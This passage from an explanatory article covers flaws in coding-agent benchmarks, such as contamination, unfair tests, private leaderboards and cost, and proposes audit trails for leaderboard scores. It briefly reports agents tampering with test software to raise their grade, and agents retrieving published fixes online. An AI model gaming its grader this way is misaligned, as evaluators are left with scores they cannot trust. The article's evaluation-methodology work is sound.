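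Datacurve published a revision in June that, according to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), removed unreliable tests and repaired environments in which newer software packages had changed the results. Both problems are among the causes Kim had suggested, and repeating the same check would show whether the four tasks now pass. The revision also moved grading into a fresh container, so an agent can no longer affect its grade by tampering with the test software.

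Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions. Scores rose by 0.9 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% but remained first of the ten. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but the 9.1-point gain is a reason not to compare scores across the two versions.

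Kim also questioned how widely anyone had verified that the tasks were original. Kim had checked only one, which concerns `matchEach`, a function for the TypeScript library ts-pattern, and found no trace of the function in the library's code, issues or pull requests. Datacurve later searched the source projects for code similar to any of its tasks. As of 5 June it had found none, so agents could not have copied a solution from a project's history.

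The protection weakens with time, however. Anyone can download the tasks, tests and reference solutions, and all six models in the table above came out after the benchmark. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation says that reviewers can use the reference solutions to check tasks, which is how Kim found the four failures. But a company could train on them, deliberately or by accident. A second, private set of tasks by the same programmers would help show whether this has happened.

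Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells training data to the kind of company whose models it ranks, and Shi presents DeepSWE as part of an effort to show that good data improves models. A model trained on Datacurve's data might do well because it has practised on similar tasks written by the same group of programmers, even if it has never seen the benchmark. If Datacurve named the developers it sells to, readers could look for such an advantage. The company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro has the same conflict of interest. Its later technical report describes the audit's result more cautiously, as disagreement between the tests and a model acting as judge.

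The tasks do not represent all of software engineering either. Shi acknowledges that they underrepresent finding bugs and refactoring because the designers wanted long tasks.

Writing such tasks takes a long time. Each FrontierCode task took over 40 hours of work, and at that rate 113 tasks would take about 4,500 hours, more than two years of one person's work. Running the benchmark with Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting cost $21.63 per attempt, so four attempts at every task cost almost $9,800. *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, an unofficial analysis, puts the cost of 13,424 attempts by various models at $64,697.

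### New issues every month

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep SWE-bench's method but apply it continually to recent issues. An agent's model cannot have learned a fix that programmers wrote after its training ended. The difficulty is preparing thousands of projects without a person installing each one, so SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, automates the process:

1. Search GitHub's activity records for pull requests in Python projects that resolve an issue and change the tests.
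2. Have a language model read the project's files and write the installation commands. If they fail, it can revise them.
3. Run the tests before and after the fix, and keep tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test.
4. Have another model estimate how clear the issue is, how hard the task is and whether the tests are fair. It learned to do this from the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard runs all models in a common harness and marks a result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection to other programming languages.

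SWE-bench-Live, a project led by Microsoft researchers, installs each project with an agent called RepoLaunch, which tries commands in a container until the project's tests run. RepoLaunch can install only package versions that existed at the time of the issue, since newer versions might break old code. The first release, in 2025, had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands resolved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of Verified in the same setup. Contamination may explain part of that difference, but human reviewers had also removed many of the hardest tasks from Verified.

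New tasks do not solve the other problems with pull requests. Contributors still write tests for their own solution, and an automatic filter will miss some of the unfair tests. The fix is online by the time the task enters the benchmark, so an agent with internet access can look it up. As agents write more of the code that projects merge, one of the models under test may have written a new task's reference patch, and the tests would then match that model's naming habits.

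A changing task set also makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose one agent scores 50% on August's tasks and a newer agent scores 52% on October's. If October's tasks are harder and the first agent would have scored only 44% on them, the true improvement is about eight points rather than two. With 50 tasks a month, each of these scores also has a standard error of about seven points.

Running some older agents on each new set helps to separate the two effects. The simplest statistical version is the Rasch model, which gives agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ a difficulty $z_j$:

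$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ resolves task } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

If enough agents attempt tasks from both months, the model can place all the agents on one scale. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a version of the model to DeepSWE and tested it on held-out results. When comparing one success with one failure, it gave the success a higher predicted probability about 84% of the time. However, the method requires old AI models to remain available, and someone has to pay for the extra runs.

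Models with different training cutoffs are also hard to compare fairly. A task from June is new to a model whose training ended in May but possibly familiar to one whose training ended in August. A fair ranking can use only tasks written after the latest cutoff among the models, which may leave very few. A fixed private set may be better for tracking long-term progress, while a fresh set may be better for checking a new model for contamination.

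### What private tasks protect

Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses non-public code. One practical reason, according to Jain, is that agents can use the web as they would in ordinary work, because the fix was never online. On public tasks, evaluators have to block the web to stop agents from finding the fix, which also blocks legitimate research.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret makes it harder for other developers to train on them, but it does not stop the owner from tuning its own models to the benchmark. Cursor, which develops both models and CursorBench, could do this unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Testing another company's model also means sending the tasks to that company, so the owner has to trust it not to keep them for training.

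Outsiders cannot check whether the tests reject correct solutions, whether the tasks suit one company's product or whether the score is reproducible. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 prominently featured the model's results on CursorBench 3.1, and Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can verify them. Anyone could have discovered that Composer's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by about 20 points when the model had no access to the fixes, but outside researchers cannot run an equivalent check on CursorBench.

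A difference between two scores is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks. Ganhotra also cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's composition. If each model attempted 100 tasks once, and the scores are treated as separate samples, the 4.6-point gap has a standard error of 6.4 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 2 points, and the same gap would be good evidence of an improvement.

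The owner of a private benchmark could disclose the number of tasks, the languages and the error margins without revealing any solutions. It could also let an independent reviewer inspect a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The organisations that hold SWE-Bench Pro's private sets and Specific Labs' Real-SWE are at least not ranking coding models of their own.

### Contests without a fixed maximum

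*AlgoTune* (2025), by Ori Press and colleagues, measures how much faster an agent can make a program, so scores aren't capped at 100% as they are on a pass-or-fail benchmark. Its 154 tasks are functions from mathematics, science and computing, such as compressing data or factorising a matrix. The agent's code must still give valid answers.

If the agent's version of task $i$ runs $s_i$ times as fast as the reference, its score over $N$ tasks is the harmonic mean:

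$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{1/s_1 + \dots + 1/s_N}$$

A slower or invalid solution counts as 1, as if the agent had kept the reference. The formula stops one very large speed-up from dominating the score. With two tasks, a hundredfold speed-up on one and none on the other gives 1.98, whereas the ordinary average would be 50.5. It also keeps the score below 2 if half of the tasks cannot be made faster.

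The researchers' own agent achieved an average speed-up of 1.72× with models from 2025, mostly through familiar techniques such as switching to a faster library. It did not discover new algorithms. The benchmark tests whether an agent can measure a program, find what slows it down and try alternatives. Because the functions are self-contained, it is a poor test of how well an agent works in a large codebase or interprets a vague request.

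*CodeClash* (2025), from several of SWE-bench's creators, has agents compete against each other. Each agent maintains a program that plays a game, such as poker or Battlesnake, in which programs steer snakes around a board. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the agents edit their programs, which then play many games. The agents can study the records of those games before the next round, but nobody tells them what to improve.

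The results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An agent with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The ratings can keep spreading as better agents arrive, but they measure only relative strength. If every agent improved equally, the ratings would stay the same, so a fixed opponent is useful for detecting such improvement. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost every round against a leading human-written program in one of the games.

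CodeClash tests skills that issue benchmarks mostly leave out, including choosing goals, learning from results and keeping code workable as it grows. Because the agent's task is to write a winning program, the benchmark also cannot reject an unusual design for using the wrong function name. But success may depend more on game strategy than on engineering, and a model may have learned published strategies for well-known games in training. The number of tournaments also grows quickly as models are added. Eight models form 28 pairs, so running ten tournaments per pair in each of six games took 1,680 tournaments, and sixteen models would need 7,200.

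### An audit trail for every leaderboard

All four remedies leave faults that a reader cannot see in the score. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail containing:

- **Audit results:** how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed.
- **Hidden requirements:** the names and other details that the tests demand but the instructions omit.
- **Leakage checks:** what the evaluators did to limit contamination and answer retrieval.
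- **A second score:** the result on a cleaner subset, where one exists.

Ganhotra also wants the trail to include the remaining uncertainty and to accompany scores on companies' internal benchmarks. Developers already disclose some of this. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro in its announcement of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic mentioned in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some tasks. But readers cannot tell from these footnotes how many points of a score are in doubt.

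The second score would often be the most informative part. Suppose two agents each pass 400 of Verified's 500 tasks, so both score 80% overall. Of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, the first agent passes 40 and the second passes 70. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first scores 86.1% and the second 78.9%, so the second agent's result depends much more on guessing, memory or retrieval. Evaluators should choose the subset before they see the scores, or a company could pick one that makes its model look better.

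Hidden requirements are riskier to publish, because a list of the function names that tests expect would help future models pass for the wrong reason. It would be safer to publish the type of flaw for each task and either add the missing detail to the instructions or stop using the task.

Some checks cost almost nothing. Kim ran all of DeepSWE's reference solutions in less than an hour for under a dollar. Human review costs far more. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers each judged 286 flagged tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour, the total would be most of a working year for one engineer. This is a reasonable expense for a benchmark that companies use to sell products, especially since its owner pays it only once. A small research group might struggle to afford it, and a benchmark that changes every month would need new reviews each time.

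Models can reduce the work by choosing which tasks people should examine. Reviewing all 731 of Pro's public tasks in the same way would have taken 3,655 reviews, so OpenAI's automatic filter avoided about 60% of them. But models are not reliable enough to make the final decision. In the same audit, OpenAI's agents identified less than half as many tasks with weak tests as the engineers did. In Rajan's study, most of the model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch.

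A filter's misses are harder to find because nobody looks at the tasks it passes, but reviewers could check a random sample of those tasks. If they examined 60 of the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter passed and found none broken, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 445, or about 22 tasks, were broken. The audit trail could then report that limit. If five engineers examined each task, the check would add 300 reviews.
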